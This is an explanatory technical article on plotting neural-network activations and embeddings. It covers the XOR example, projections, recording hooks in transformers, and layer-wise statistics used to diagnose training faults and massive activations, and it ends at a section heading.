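# Plotting activations and embeddings to see how a neural network transforms its inputs

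## What the plots show: activations, layers and projections

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. These steps produce thousands or millions of intermediate numbers, which anyone who can run the network can save. Researchers plot these numbers to see how the network rearranges its inputs, for example whether it separates photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and at which step. Engineers use the same plots to look for faults in training and in data. To read such a plot, one first needs to know what a single dot or coloured cell stands for.

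### Units, layers and vectors

The smallest part of a network is the unit, or neuron. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. *Neural Networks*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2024), gives the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.1), the sum is 0.87. The sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns this into 0.70, the unit's activation for that input. The weights and bias are fixed after training, but the activation changes with the input. A simpler and very common nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

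A layer is a set of units that all receive the same list of numbers. If a layer has 100 units, each input to the network produces 100 activations there, and this list of 100 numbers is the layer's activation vector for that input. Many papers call it a hidden representation. The next layer receives this vector, so the network is a chain of functions. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* defines each of these functions as mapping one vector of values to another.

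A list of two numbers is also a point on a sheet of paper. A list of 100 numbers is a point in a space of 100 dimensions, which nobody can picture but where the usual formulas for distance and angle still work. When a thousand photographs pass through the network, each layer turns them into a cloud of a thousand points, one per photograph. Each layer is therefore a new arrangement of the same inputs. The course notes *neural nets as distribution transformers* describe a deep network this way, as a device that reshapes one cloud of data into the next until it reaches the output.

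An "embedding" is a vector that a model uses to represent an input or part of one, such as a word. Some authors also use the term for the two-dimensional picture that an analyst computes afterwards, which the network never uses.

### A network small enough to plot whole

When a layer has two units, its activation vectors can be plotted directly. The standard example is exclusive or (XOR), a function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the kind then in use, which outputs 1 on one side of a straight line and 0 on the other, cannot compute XOR. If it could, there would be a line for which w1x1 + w2x2 + b is positive at (0,1) and (1,0), and zero or negative at (0,0) and (1,1). Adding the two positive values gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, but adding the other two gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0, so no such line exists.

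One hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output, removes the obstacle. Jurafsky and Martin present a solution from an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, with two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2h2

| Input (x1, x2) | Sums before ReLU | Activation vector (h1, h2) | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
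| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The four inputs start at the corners of a square, with the two classes on opposite diagonals. A scatterplot of the third column shows that the hidden layer maps them to three points, and that the line h1 − 2h2 = 0.5 separates the "1" cases from the "0" cases. The output unit then only has to compute which side of the line a point is on.

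The second column shows the weighted sums before the ReLU. These points lie in a row at (0, −1), (1, 0) and (2, 1), with the "1" cases in the middle, so no straight line can separate the "1" cases from both ends. The ReLU moves the first point from (0, −1) to (0, 0), so the points no longer lie in a row and a straight line can separate the "1" cases from the others.

The hidden vector is (1, 0) both when only x1 is on and when only x2 is on. Since the output depends only on the hidden vector, no later step can recover which input was on. This is harmless for XOR, because the answer is the same in both cases. The weighted sums, not the ReLU, merge the two cases by adding x1 and x2 with equal weight.

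### From two units to thousands

Christopher Olah, a machine-learning researcher, did much to popularise this way of looking at networks. His essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) used networks with only a few units per layer to show what each layer did to two curves on a plane. The hidden layers bent and stretched the plane until the curves lay apart, and the last layer separated them with a straight line. Olah also proved that a layer never tears or folds the space or merges points if it has as many units as inputs, uses the smooth S-shaped function tanh, and has a weight matrix that flattens no direction. The theorem does not cover ReLU, which sends every negative number to zero, and the XOR network's weights also flatten a direction. It follows that a network of such layers with two units each cannot separate a disc of one class from a surrounding ring of the other,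 however many layers it has. The one Olah trained got stuck at about 80% accuracy, but adding a third unit per layer made the classes easy to separate.

A reader can check such claims by eye because the drawings leave nothing out. Useful networks are far wider. In *Visualizing Representations* (2015), Olah examined a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each image is a list of 784 pixel values. He could not plot these vectors directly, so he drew graphs that joined each image to its nearest neighbours. The ten digits were tangled together at the input but much better separated in the hidden layer. He noted that the basic idea was not his and that such pictures were already fairly common.

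Even that hidden layer is small. In *Looking at activations*, a handout for a deep-learning course, Fleuret counts up to 18,000 numbers in a single layer for an MNIST digit in LeNet, an early image network, and up to 800,000 for a photograph in the much deeper ResNet-152. Plotting vectors this long requires a projection, a picture in two or three dimensions computed from the full vectors. Every projection loses some information. For example, if we plot only the first two coordinates of (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 9), the vectors appear as the same dot even though they are nine units apart.

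Different kinds of plot preserve different information about activations. A histogram counts how many of a layer's activations fall into each range of values. It can show that a layer outputs mostly zeros, but not which input produced which value. A heat map shows this by giving each value its own coloured cell, for instance with one row per input and one column per unit, but it becomes unreadable when there are too many cells. The layers of image networks preserve the layout of the photograph, so a heat map of one group of units looks like a blurred photograph. Fleuret reproduces a well-known example from Yosinski and colleagues, in which one such group had high activations on the faces of people and animals, although the network's training labels had no category for faces. He also warns that most maps from deeper layers are hard to interpret.

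The other two kinds are scatterplots with one dot per activation vector. In a linear projection, each axis is a weighted sum of the activations; principal component analysis (PCA) picks the axes along which the points vary most. A neighbour-based map, such as t-SNE or UMAP, arranges the dots so that vectors close together in the full space stay close on the page, at the expense of larger distances. The axes of a t-SNE plot therefore have no meaning of their own, as *Visualizing Representations* points out.

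Olah later became less enthusiastic about topology, the study of properties preserved under stretching and bending, as a theory of networks. In a 2025 comment on *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), a post that built on his first essay, he wrote that he had made little progress with topology after a decade. He had had more success treating concepts as directions in activation space and tracing how they connect. His criticism of topology doesn't extend to the practice of plotting activations.

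### Language models: one vector per token

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a separate activation vector at each token position, so identifying a vector takes a position as well as a layer. The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each. That embedding is the starting value of the vector at its position, which the layers then update. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The layers come in pairs. An attention layer copies information from some positions to others, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small stack of ordinary layers like the XOR network) works on each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding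 and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a logit, a raw score, for each possible next token.

The word "bank" has the same token embedding in "river bank" and "savings bank". A few layers later, the two vectors differ because attention has added information from the preceding word. In the usual left-to-right design, later words have no effect, because the vector at a position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains. A dot in a scatterplot of a language model therefore stands for one position in one text at one layer. A sentence of twenty tokens in a model with sixty pairs of layers yields 1,200 such vectors, counting one after each pair. According to Elhage and colleagues, these vectors have from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands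 in large ones. *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a description of a large Chinese model released in 2026, gives a figure of 7,168.

The coordinates of the residual stream also differ from the units of an ordinary layer because no nonlinear function acts on them one at a time. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. A striking column in a heat map of the residual stream may therefore result from an arbitrary choice of axes. A column for a unit inside an MLP is more reasonable to interpret on its own, since the nonlinear function applies to that unit separately.

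### States, operations and information

These plots show where the inputs lie after each layer but not the operations that moved them there, although people often describe the plots as showing how information flows through a network. If the second hidden unit in the XOR network were replaced with one that multiplies its inputs, h2 = x1 × x2, the scatterplot of the four points would be identical. The two versions still compute different functions, since for the input (0.5, 0.5) the original unit outputs 0 and the replacement outputs 0.25. The plot also doesn't determine how the network computes its output from the hidden layer. If the output rule were y = h1, the hidden layer would look the same, but the network would output 2 for the input (1, 1).

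The same gap is a practical problem in large models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes activations as representing information, and weights as reading it, transforming it and writing the result. Finding a pattern in the activations does not directly reveal which weights produce or use it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) judge that researchers have learned a good deal about intermediate representations but rather little about how the parameters compute with them. They demonstrated their method for splitting weights into simple working parts on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

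In his second essay, Olah found a pattern that his plot could not explain. He made a t-SNE map of the vectors that a translation network held after reading each English sentence, and was surprised to find that the sentences grouped mainly by their first word. He suggested two explanations, both equally consistent with the map: the network was about to produce the first French word and might need information about the first English word most, or the first word might be the hardest to translate.

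The plots also don't measure information in Claude Shannon's technical sense. Mutual information is the number of bits that a layer's activations provide about which input the network received. The XOR network's four equally likely inputs carry 2 bits. Its hidden layer keeps 1.5, because two of the inputs produce the same activations, which leaves one bit unresolved half the time. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) tried to track mutual information during the training of a network with 4,096 possible inputs. To compute it, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted every activation into one of 30 equal intervals. The estimate fell during training, as if the layers were discarding information.

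Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the fall in estimated mutual information came from sorting the activations into intervals. In a network without random noise whose nonlinear function always rises, as tanh and the sigmoid do, different inputs almost always keep different activation vectors, even if they differ only slightly. The true mutual information is therefore constant for a finite set of inputs, and with finer intervals the estimates climbed towards the full 12 bits. During training, the activation vectors for inputs of the same class had crowded together until they shared intervals, and a scatterplot can show this kind of crowding.

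In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformers, too, almost surely produce different vectors at the last token for different prompts, provided the model uses smooth nonlinear functions and starts training from random weights. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six language models. Overlapping dots in a plot of a language model therefore don't indicate an exact merger like the one in the XOR example. The vectors are close together along the plotted axes, but the full vectors still differ, whether or not any later layer uses the difference.

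## Recording activations: which inputs, layers and positions

Plots of the same network can look quite different depending on which inputs, layer and, in a language model, token positions the analyst chooses, and on how they process the vectors before projecting them. Readers need to know these choices to judge a published plot, because the points alone don't show them.

### Inputs

A large network can fit its training examples so closely that their classes lie far apart in a late layer while the classes of new examples still overlap. A plot showing how the network handles new data therefore needs inputs that were held out of training. Training inputs are better for finding mislabelled examples or studying training itself.

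The mix of classes also affects the plot. Suppose two classes have average vectors 6 units apart along some direction, and each class has a variance of 1 around its own average. If the classes make up shares p and 1 − p of the sample, the total variance along that direction is 1 + p(1 − p) × 36, which is 10 for a balanced sample but only 1.36 if one class supplies 1% of the inputs. If an unrelated direction has a variance of 4, PCA's first axis will show the class difference in the balanced sample and the unrelated direction in the unbalanced one. Balancing the sample makes rare classes visible, but crowded regions of the plot correspond to common inputs only if inputs are sampled as they occur.

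A language model produces many vectors from one text, and these tend to be correlated because the tokens share a subject, a style and much of their preceding context. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, ran 64 passages of 2,048 tokens through LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. The passages, all from books published before 1919, gave 131,072 vectors at each recording point. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the effective number of independent observations as n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the number of vectors, m the number per text and r the correlation between vectors from the same text in the quantity being averaged. Even if r is only 0.05, the 131,072 vectors are equivalent to about 1,270 independent ones. For GPT-2, an older model, Ning and colleagues used 128 passages of 1,024 tokens,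 which gives the same total but, with the same r, an effective number of about 2,510.

Taking a few positions from many texts is better than taking every position from a few texts. Colouring the dots by text makes it easy to check whether an apparent category comes from a single book.

### Layers and capture points

In a classifier, analysts usually record the penultimate layer, the last one before the output scores. Each class's score is a weighted sum of this layer's activations, so the output scores can distinguish classes that a flat boundary separates in this layer. To see where the separation arose, the analyst has to record every layer, or at least several spread over the depth of the network.

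"Layer" is ambiguous in a transformer. One attention layer and one MLP form a block, and in most current designs a normalisation step, which rescales the vector to a standard size, precedes each of them. Ning and colleagues record six capture points per block:

| Point | What it records |
|---|---|
| 1 | Residual stream after the first normalisation, as attention receives it |
| 2 | Output of attention |
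| 3 | Residual stream after adding the attention output |
| 4 | Residual stream after the second normalisation, as the MLP receives it |
| 5 | Output of the MLP |
| 6 | Residual stream after adding the MLP output |

Points 3 and 6 hold the running total, so they suit questions about what is available to later layers. Activations from neighbouring blocks tend to look alike at these points, because most of the total carries over from one block to the next. Points 2 and 5 isolate one component's contribution, so they are the right points for comparing attention with MLPs. Points 1 and 4 are closest to each component's input, but normalisation has removed most of the information about the vector's length. None of the six points is inside the MLP, so a heat map of individual MLP units needs another capture point, just after the MLP's nonlinear function.

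### Token positions

To study a whole prompt, analysts often record the vector at the last token, because in a left-to-right model only that position can reflect the entire prompt. But this vector may reflect the model's prediction of the next token more than the subject of the text. *Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies small transformers that predict cellular automata (grids of cells updated by a local rule) and describes two roles for each token, making the current prediction and storing context for later ones. If some prompts end in a question mark and others in a full stop, a last-token plot may separate them by punctuation. Giving every prompt the same ending avoids this.

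If the question is about a particular word, the activation should come from that word's token, or from its last token if the model splits the word into several. Averaging over all positions gives a summary that depends less on how the text ends. The convention also varies with the model. BERT, an older model in which every position can use information from words on both sides, has a special first token for classification.

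The first and last positions need particular care. When software pads short texts to a common length, the padding tokens get vectors too, so the last position may be a padding token. The first position in models such as LLaMA-7B often has an extremely long vector because of "massive activations", and Ning and colleagues left it out of many of their plots.

### Recording hooks

Most researchers save activations with hooks. A hook is a function that the analyst attaches to one part of a network and that runs whenever that part does. PyTorch's *Modules* (2026), part of the documentation for a widely used neural-network library, lists visualising activations among the uses. A forward hook runs just after its module (PyTorch's term for a building block such as a layer) has computed its output, and it receives both the module's input and its output. In pseudocode:

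```
switch the model to evaluation mode
saved = empty lists, one per capture point

function hook(module, input, output):
    # output has the shape texts x positions x dimensions
    v = the wanted positions of output
    append a 16-bit copy of v to saved[module]
    return nothing

attach hook to each chosen module
with gradient tracking off:
    for each batch of texts:
        run the model on the batch       # the hooks run here
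        save text number, position and token for each vector
remove the hooks
```

Evaluation mode matters because some modules behave differently during training. In training mode, dropout sets random activations to zero, and batch normalisation rescales each input using the other inputs in the batch. Batch normalisation also updates its running averages, so recording in training mode would change the model. The hook returns nothing because PyTorch would replace the module's output with any value the hook returned. It saves a copy because a later step may overwrite the original numbers in place.

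*Modules* also contains a small example network in which it is easy to record the wrong values. Its first layer is a module, but the ReLU that follows is a plain function call, to which no hook can attach. A hook that saves the first layer's output therefore records the weighted sums before the ReLU, which in the XOR network were the three points in a row. To get the values after the ReLU, one can hook the next module and save its input. This also works for capture point 3, a sum inside the block that is usually not the output of any module but is the input to the second normalisation. *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a note on the library's developer forum, explains that hooks run when code calls the module itself, so code that calls the module's `forward()` function directly skips them. The lists then stay empty, and no error appears.

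Several libraries do this work for the analyst, and all of those below had new releases in 2026. For language models, the simplest is Hugging Face's Transformers library. Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) dates its version 5.22.2 to 6 November. The option `output_hidden_states` returns the embeddings plus one array per layer, so a model with 32 layers gives 33 arrays. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* warns that some models apply normalisation or other processing to the last hidden state, so the final array may not be comparable with the others. During text generation, a model that caches its earlier computations returns hidden states for only the newest position at each step, so the analyst has to collect them across steps.

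TransformerLens names every point where activations can be captured and can return the activations from all of them in one run. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* recommends filtering by name to save memory. It also warns that hooks added by hand stay in place until removed, so a forgotten one can affect later runs. Versions before April 2026 adjusted a model's weights on loading, for instance by centring those that write to the residual stream. The new loader keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the old processing (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). The adjustments are meant to leave the model's predictions unchanged, but they change the recorded vectors, so a plot's caption should give the library version and settings.

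nnsight, which had a release in November, lets users write ordinary Python that reads any module's output. It can run the same code remotely for models too large for the user's own machine, on a shared service that Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, introduced. TDHook, a smaller library with a September release, attaches and removes its hooks automatically. TorchLens records every operation in a PyTorch model, not only the modules, so it would catch the ReLU in the example above. Its developers withdrew one release that they had numbered by mistake and recommend 2.16.0 or 2.17.x; pepy.tech's *torchlens*, a download tracker, dates version 2.17.0 to 1 May.

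### Storage

Recording everything soon fills a disk. LLaMA-7B has 32 blocks and 4,096 dimensions, and a 16-bit number takes two bytes. For the 64 passages of 2,048 tokens:

64 × 2,048 = 131,072 vectors

131,072 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.07 GB per capture point

1.07 GB × 6 points × 32 blocks ≈ 206 GB

This is about fifteen times the size of the model's weights at the same precision. Recording only point 6 in each block cuts it to 34 GB. Keeping only the last token of each passage, at all 192 capture points, takes 0.1 GB but leaves just 64 dots per plot.

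Ning and colleagues instead used PCA to reduce the LLaMA vectors from 4,096 dimensions to 512 before plotting, which would bring the 206 GB down to about 26 GB. They report minimal impact on the results. They measured vector lengths on the full vectors, because dropping dimensions can only shorten a vector. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) gives 10 to 100 dimensions as the usual target for such preprocessing, so 512 is cautious. However, PCA discards the directions with the least variance, and a property that interests the analyst may lie along one of them.

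Random subsampling avoids that risk, and a scatterplot of millions of dots would be unreadable anyway. Ning and colleagues fitted UMAP to 100,000 randomly chosen vectors, then plotted a different random set of 500,000.

### Preprocessing and outliers

Centring, a step in standard PCA, subtracts the average vector from every vector. This removes whatever all the inputs have in common, but it also loses the location of the origin. Ning and colleagues skipped centring to keep the origin in place, though the first axis may then mostly reflect the average vector. If a plot combines several layers, centring each layer separately also erases the differences between the layers' averages.

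Scaling to unit length divides each vector by its norm, so that only its direction remains. For example, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). Ning and colleagues did this when plotting all layers together, because the longer vectors of the later layers otherwise dominated the plot. Scaling is a poor choice if the information of interest is in the length, and it can turn a vector close to zero into a unit-length vector with an arbitrary direction.

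The order of these two steps matters. Scaling the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) to unit length and then centring them leaves them 0.2 units apart. Centring first turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which already have unit length and are 2 units apart.

Averaging over texts leaves only the differences between positions and layers, while averaging over positions leaves only those between texts and layers. Either kind of averaging also makes groups look more distinct than they are. Suppose two groups of vectors have averages 1 unit apart, and each group has a standard deviation of 1 along the line joining the averages. A cut halfway between the averages misclassifies about 31% of the individual vectors. If each dot is instead the average of 64 independent vectors, the standard deviation falls to 1/8 and the cut misclassifies about 3 dots in 100,000. A clear gap in a plot of averages is therefore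 weak evidence that the individual vectors separate.

A single extreme vector can also spoil a plot. Suppose 1,000 points in 100 dimensions have a variance of 1 along every axis, and one of them is moved 1,000 units out along the first axis. Its squared distance, averaged over the 1,000 points, adds about 1,000²/1,000 = 1,000 to that axis's variance. The first principal component then points almost exactly at the outlier and accounts for about 1,000/1,100, or 91%, of the total variance. The other 999 points take up less than 1% of the plot's width, so any groups that differed along that axis are no longer visible.

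The analyst can leave out the outlier, as Ning and colleagues often did with the first token position, or scale all vectors to unit length, which let them keep that position in other plots. Either way, the point is worth identifying first, because it may be a corrupted file or a padding token that should not have been in the data. De Bodt and colleagues list finding outliers and processing errors among the practical benefits of plotting.

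## Activation statistics by layer: finding training faults and changing designs

An analyst can find many faults without projecting the activations, by plotting simple statistics such as their average, their spread or the share of zeros, with one point per layer. These charts need little enough computation to make during training, and some are useful before training begins.

### Four basic plots

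| Plot | Usual healthy appearance | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram of one layer's activations | Values spread over the range where the nonlinear function has a slope; for ReLU, a peak at zero and a tail of positive values | Sigmoid or tanh values piled up at the flat ends (saturation) |
| Mean and spread by layer | Roughly level, or a gradual rise in networks that keep a running total | A straight line up or down on a logarithmic scale (exploding or vanishing signal) |
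| Share of inputs on which each unit is active | Most units active on some inputs and not on others | Units at 0% over a large sample (dead units) |
| Vector norm by layer and token position | A smooth curve, often with a peak at the first token in language models | Isolated peaks elsewhere, or a sudden jump between layers |

Saturation slows learning by shrinking the gradients that training uses to adjust the weights. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the network's error changes with that weight. To compute gradients, the software works backwards from the output and multiplies by the slope of the nonlinear function at every unit it passes. A sigmoid unit with activation a has a slope of a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a = 0.5 but only about 0.01 when a = 0.99, so almost no gradient passes back through a unit stuck near 0 or 1. Fleuret's *Parameter initialization* shows that with saturated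 units the gradient shrinks exponentially with depth, so the earliest layers hardly learn.

A ReLU's slope is zero when its weighted sum is negative. If the sum is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero and its weights receive no gradient, so it may never recover. But zero outputs are normal in themselves. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio considered them an advantage of ReLU networks and well suited to data that are mostly zeros.

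A layer's histogram doesn't show whether its zeros come from dead units or from units that are active on only some inputs. If 100 units are each active on half the inputs, half of the activations are zero. The same is true if 50 units are always active and 50 are dead. To find dead units, the analyst has to count each unit's nonzero activations separately, over enough inputs. A unit that is active on one input in 1,000 has a 74% chance of looking dead in a sample of 300, but almost no chance in a sample of 10,000. If a histogram of ReLU outputs contains negative values, the hook recorded the inputs to the ReLU instead.

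### Glorot and Bengio's histograms

The classic source for these plots is *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* by Glorot and Bengio (2010). They wanted to know why deep networks at the time trained poorly from random starting weights. They trained networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units, mainly on small synthetic images of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses, and repeatedly recorded the activations for the same 300 test images during training.

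In a sigmoid network with four hidden layers, the last hidden layer's activations soon fell to almost 0 and stayed there for a long time before slowly recovering. With five hidden layers, they never recovered. Glorot and Bengio suggested that the last hidden layer is useless to the output layer at first, so training pushes its activations towards 0. Gradients pass easily through a tanh unit at 0, where the curve is steepest, but a sigmoid is nearly flat when its output is close to 0, so little gradient reaches the earlier layers.

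Tanh networks instead saturated one layer at a time, starting with the first, and Glorot and Bengio could not explain why. Histograms made before training also showed activations bunching more tightly around zero in each successive layer, because the usual starting weights were so small that the signal shrank as it passed through.

Glorot and Bengio's remedy was to draw the starting weights with a variance of 2/(n_in + n_out), where n_in and n_out are the sizes of the layers on either side. This is a compromise between keeping the size of activations steady from layer to layer in the forward pass and keeping the size of gradients steady in the backward pass. The test error of a five-layer tanh network fell from 27.15% to 15.60% on the shape images, but only from 1.76% to 1.64% on MNIST. The starting weights were the main difference between the networks, although Glorot and Bengio chose the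 best learning rate for each one separately.

### How a ReLU layer changes the spread

The formula above assumes that the nonlinear function is close to a straight line near zero, which is true of tanh but not of ReLU. The ReLU version takes only a few steps. Take a unit with n inputs x1 to xn, no bias, and random weights with mean 0 and variance s². Its weighted sum is

z = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn

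Squaring z gives terms such as w1²x1² and cross terms such as w1w2x1x2. The cross terms average to zero because the weights are independent and have mean 0. That leaves

average of z² = n × s² × average of x²

A random z is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU replaces the negative half with zeros. This halves the average square:

average of ReLU(z)² = (n s²/2) × average of x²

Taking square roots, each layer multiplies the root-mean-square (RMS) activation by sqrt(n s²/2). For layers of 512 units:

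| Weight spread s | Factor per layer | After ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16 | about 0.00000001 |
| 0.0625 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | about 110 |

With s = 0.01, the signal shrinks to about 10⁻⁸ of its original size after ten layers. It stays the same size when the factor by which each layer scales it is 1, which requires s = sqrt(2/n), or sqrt(2/512) = 0.0625.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) derived this rule and compared it with Glorot and Bengio's. Without the correction for the ReLU, the signal shrinks by a factor of about 0.71 per layer, to roughly 1/2,000 after 22 layers and 1/33,000 after 30. A 22-layer network learned under either rule, although its error began to fall sooner with the new one. A 30-layer network learned only under the new rule, and its gradients shrank toward zero under the old one.

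Keeping the signal steady across layers made the 30-layer network trainable, but its error on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, was still 38.56%, compared with 33.82% for a 14-layer network. The derivation also holds only at the start, because once training begins, the weights depend on the data and on each other. From then on, the only way to know the spread is to measure it.

### Networks with a running total

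Most modern networks are residual, meaning that each block adds its output to a running total, as in a transformer's residual stream. The curve therefore shouldn't be expected to stay level. If every block adds an independent contribution with a variance of 1, the total variance rises by 1 per block, which is harmless.

Brock, De and Smith (2021), in *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets*, made plotting activation statistics a routine check. They feed random noise into an untrained image network and plot three statistics for each block. The first two are the variance and the squared mean of the running total to which each block adds its output. They compute both for each channel (a group of units that apply the same weights at every place in the image), then average across channels. The third is the variance of the block's own output before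 it is added. Real images gave much the same curves as noise. The check can expose a bug before a long training run.

They used it to remove batch normalisation, a common source of programming errors. In their first attempt, the squared mean grew rapidly with depth until it exceeded the variance. By then, most of each activation was a constant offset, so different inputs produced strongly correlated activations. When they took out the ReLUs, the offset disappeared.

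ReLU outputs are never negative, so their average is above zero. The weights into a unit almost never sum to exactly zero, even when drawn from a distribution with mean 0. Multiplying a positive average by these unbalanced weights gives the unit a constant offset, and the offsets build up from block to block. To prevent this, Brock and colleagues subtracted the average from each unit's incoming weights and rescaled them. The plotted activation statistics then almost matched those of a network with batch normalisation, and networks of up to 288 layers reached comparable or better accuracy on ImageNet.

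An RMS curve alone can miss this fault, because the mean square is the squared mean plus the variance, and either can grow as the other shrinks without changing the total. It therefore helps to plot the two separately. Brock and colleagues also point out that their plots cover only the forward pass and don't directly show how gradients behave.

### Swin Transformer V2: moving the normalisation

A running total can also grow too fast. Swin Transformer, an image model from Microsoft, normalised the input of each block but added the block's output to the total unchanged. *Swin Transformer V2* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) plotted the size of the activations by layer for several versions of the model. In the large version, the layers with the largest and smallest activations differed by a factor of 10,000. A huge version with 658 million parameters broke down during training.

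They moved the normalisation to the end of each block, so every block adds an output of standard size. They also changed the attention formula to use the angle between vectors, which makes it independent of their lengths. After these changes, the activation curves were much flatter.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy before | Normalisation moved | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 81.5% | 81.6% | 81.7% |
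| Small | 83.2% | 83.3% | 83.6% |
| Base | 83.6% | 83.8% | 84.1% |

Moving the normalisation accounts for only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points here. The greater benefit was that the huge version now trained successfully, as did one with 3 billion parameters. But this doesn't isolate the effect of moving the normalisation, because both models also had the new attention formula and an extra normalisation layer after every six blocks.

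### Register tokens in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and keeps one vector for each, so the vectors' norms can be plotted as a map with the same layout as the image. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, mapped the norms for DINOv2, an image model from Meta, and saw a few bright specks in plain background areas. A histogram of the norms had two separate peaks, with most norms between 0 and 100 and 2.37% above 150.

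Further histograms showed that the outliers separated from the other patches around layer 15 of 40, appeared only after a third of the training, and occurred only in the three largest of six model sizes. To find out what the outlier vectors contained, Darcet and colleagues trained probes, small linear models that predict a property from a vector. A probe correctly located an ordinary patch in the image 41.7% of the time, but an outlier only 22.8%. Yet a single outlier vector was far better for classifying the whole image. On a set of aircraft photographs, accuracy was 79.1% with an outlier and 17.1% with an ordinary patch.

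They concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image, losing local detail in those patches. So they added a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch and are discarded at the end. When they trained DINOv2 and two other kinds of vision transformer, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, with registers, the high-norm patches disappeared.

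The benefits were less uniform. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. The success rate of LOST, a method for finding objects without labels, rose from 35.3% to 55.4% on one standard test. For OpenCLIP, the LOST score fell from 38.8% to 37.1%, although its histogram had also improved.

The explanation is also open to dispute. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) took DINOv2 models with registers and replaced every register vector, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. This should have lowered accuracy if the registers carried information about the particular image, but ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four model sizes. This suggests that the registers work mainly as constants, at least for classification.

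Retraining a large model to add registers takes a lot of compute. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the outliers to particular neurons and removed the outliers without retraining, by editing those neurons' activations while the model ran.

### Massive activations in language models

Language models also have outliers in single coordinates of the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median at that layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest magnitude was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in each short example were massive, and these were always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

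In a plot of this model's three largest activations by layer, the curve jumps at layer 2, stays almost flat until layer 30 and then drops. In an ordinary network a jump of this size would suggest a fault, so Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what the activations do. Setting the massive activations to zero at layer 2 cut average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Fixing the massive ones at their average values left accuracy at 68.94%. The model therefore depends on these activations but not on how they vary between inputs, so they work like a bias.

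Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to average | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

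All four models have activations that meet the definition of massive, but only two models depend heavily on them. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to use the curves to tell the two kinds apart.

The outliers are closely linked to attention. In each attention head, the weights on the available tokens must add up to 1, even when no token is useful. After massive activations appear, most of the weight goes to the tokens that have them, a pattern known as an attention sink. Those tokens then contribute nearly the same vector at every position. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head of a small GPT-2 model an explicit constant to attend to instead. The massive activations disappeared and the model performed as well as before. The same change did not work in a LLaMA-style model with one billion parameters, where Owen and colleagues found that the largest activation rose from 1,416 to 1,512.

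### Gated attention and later remedies

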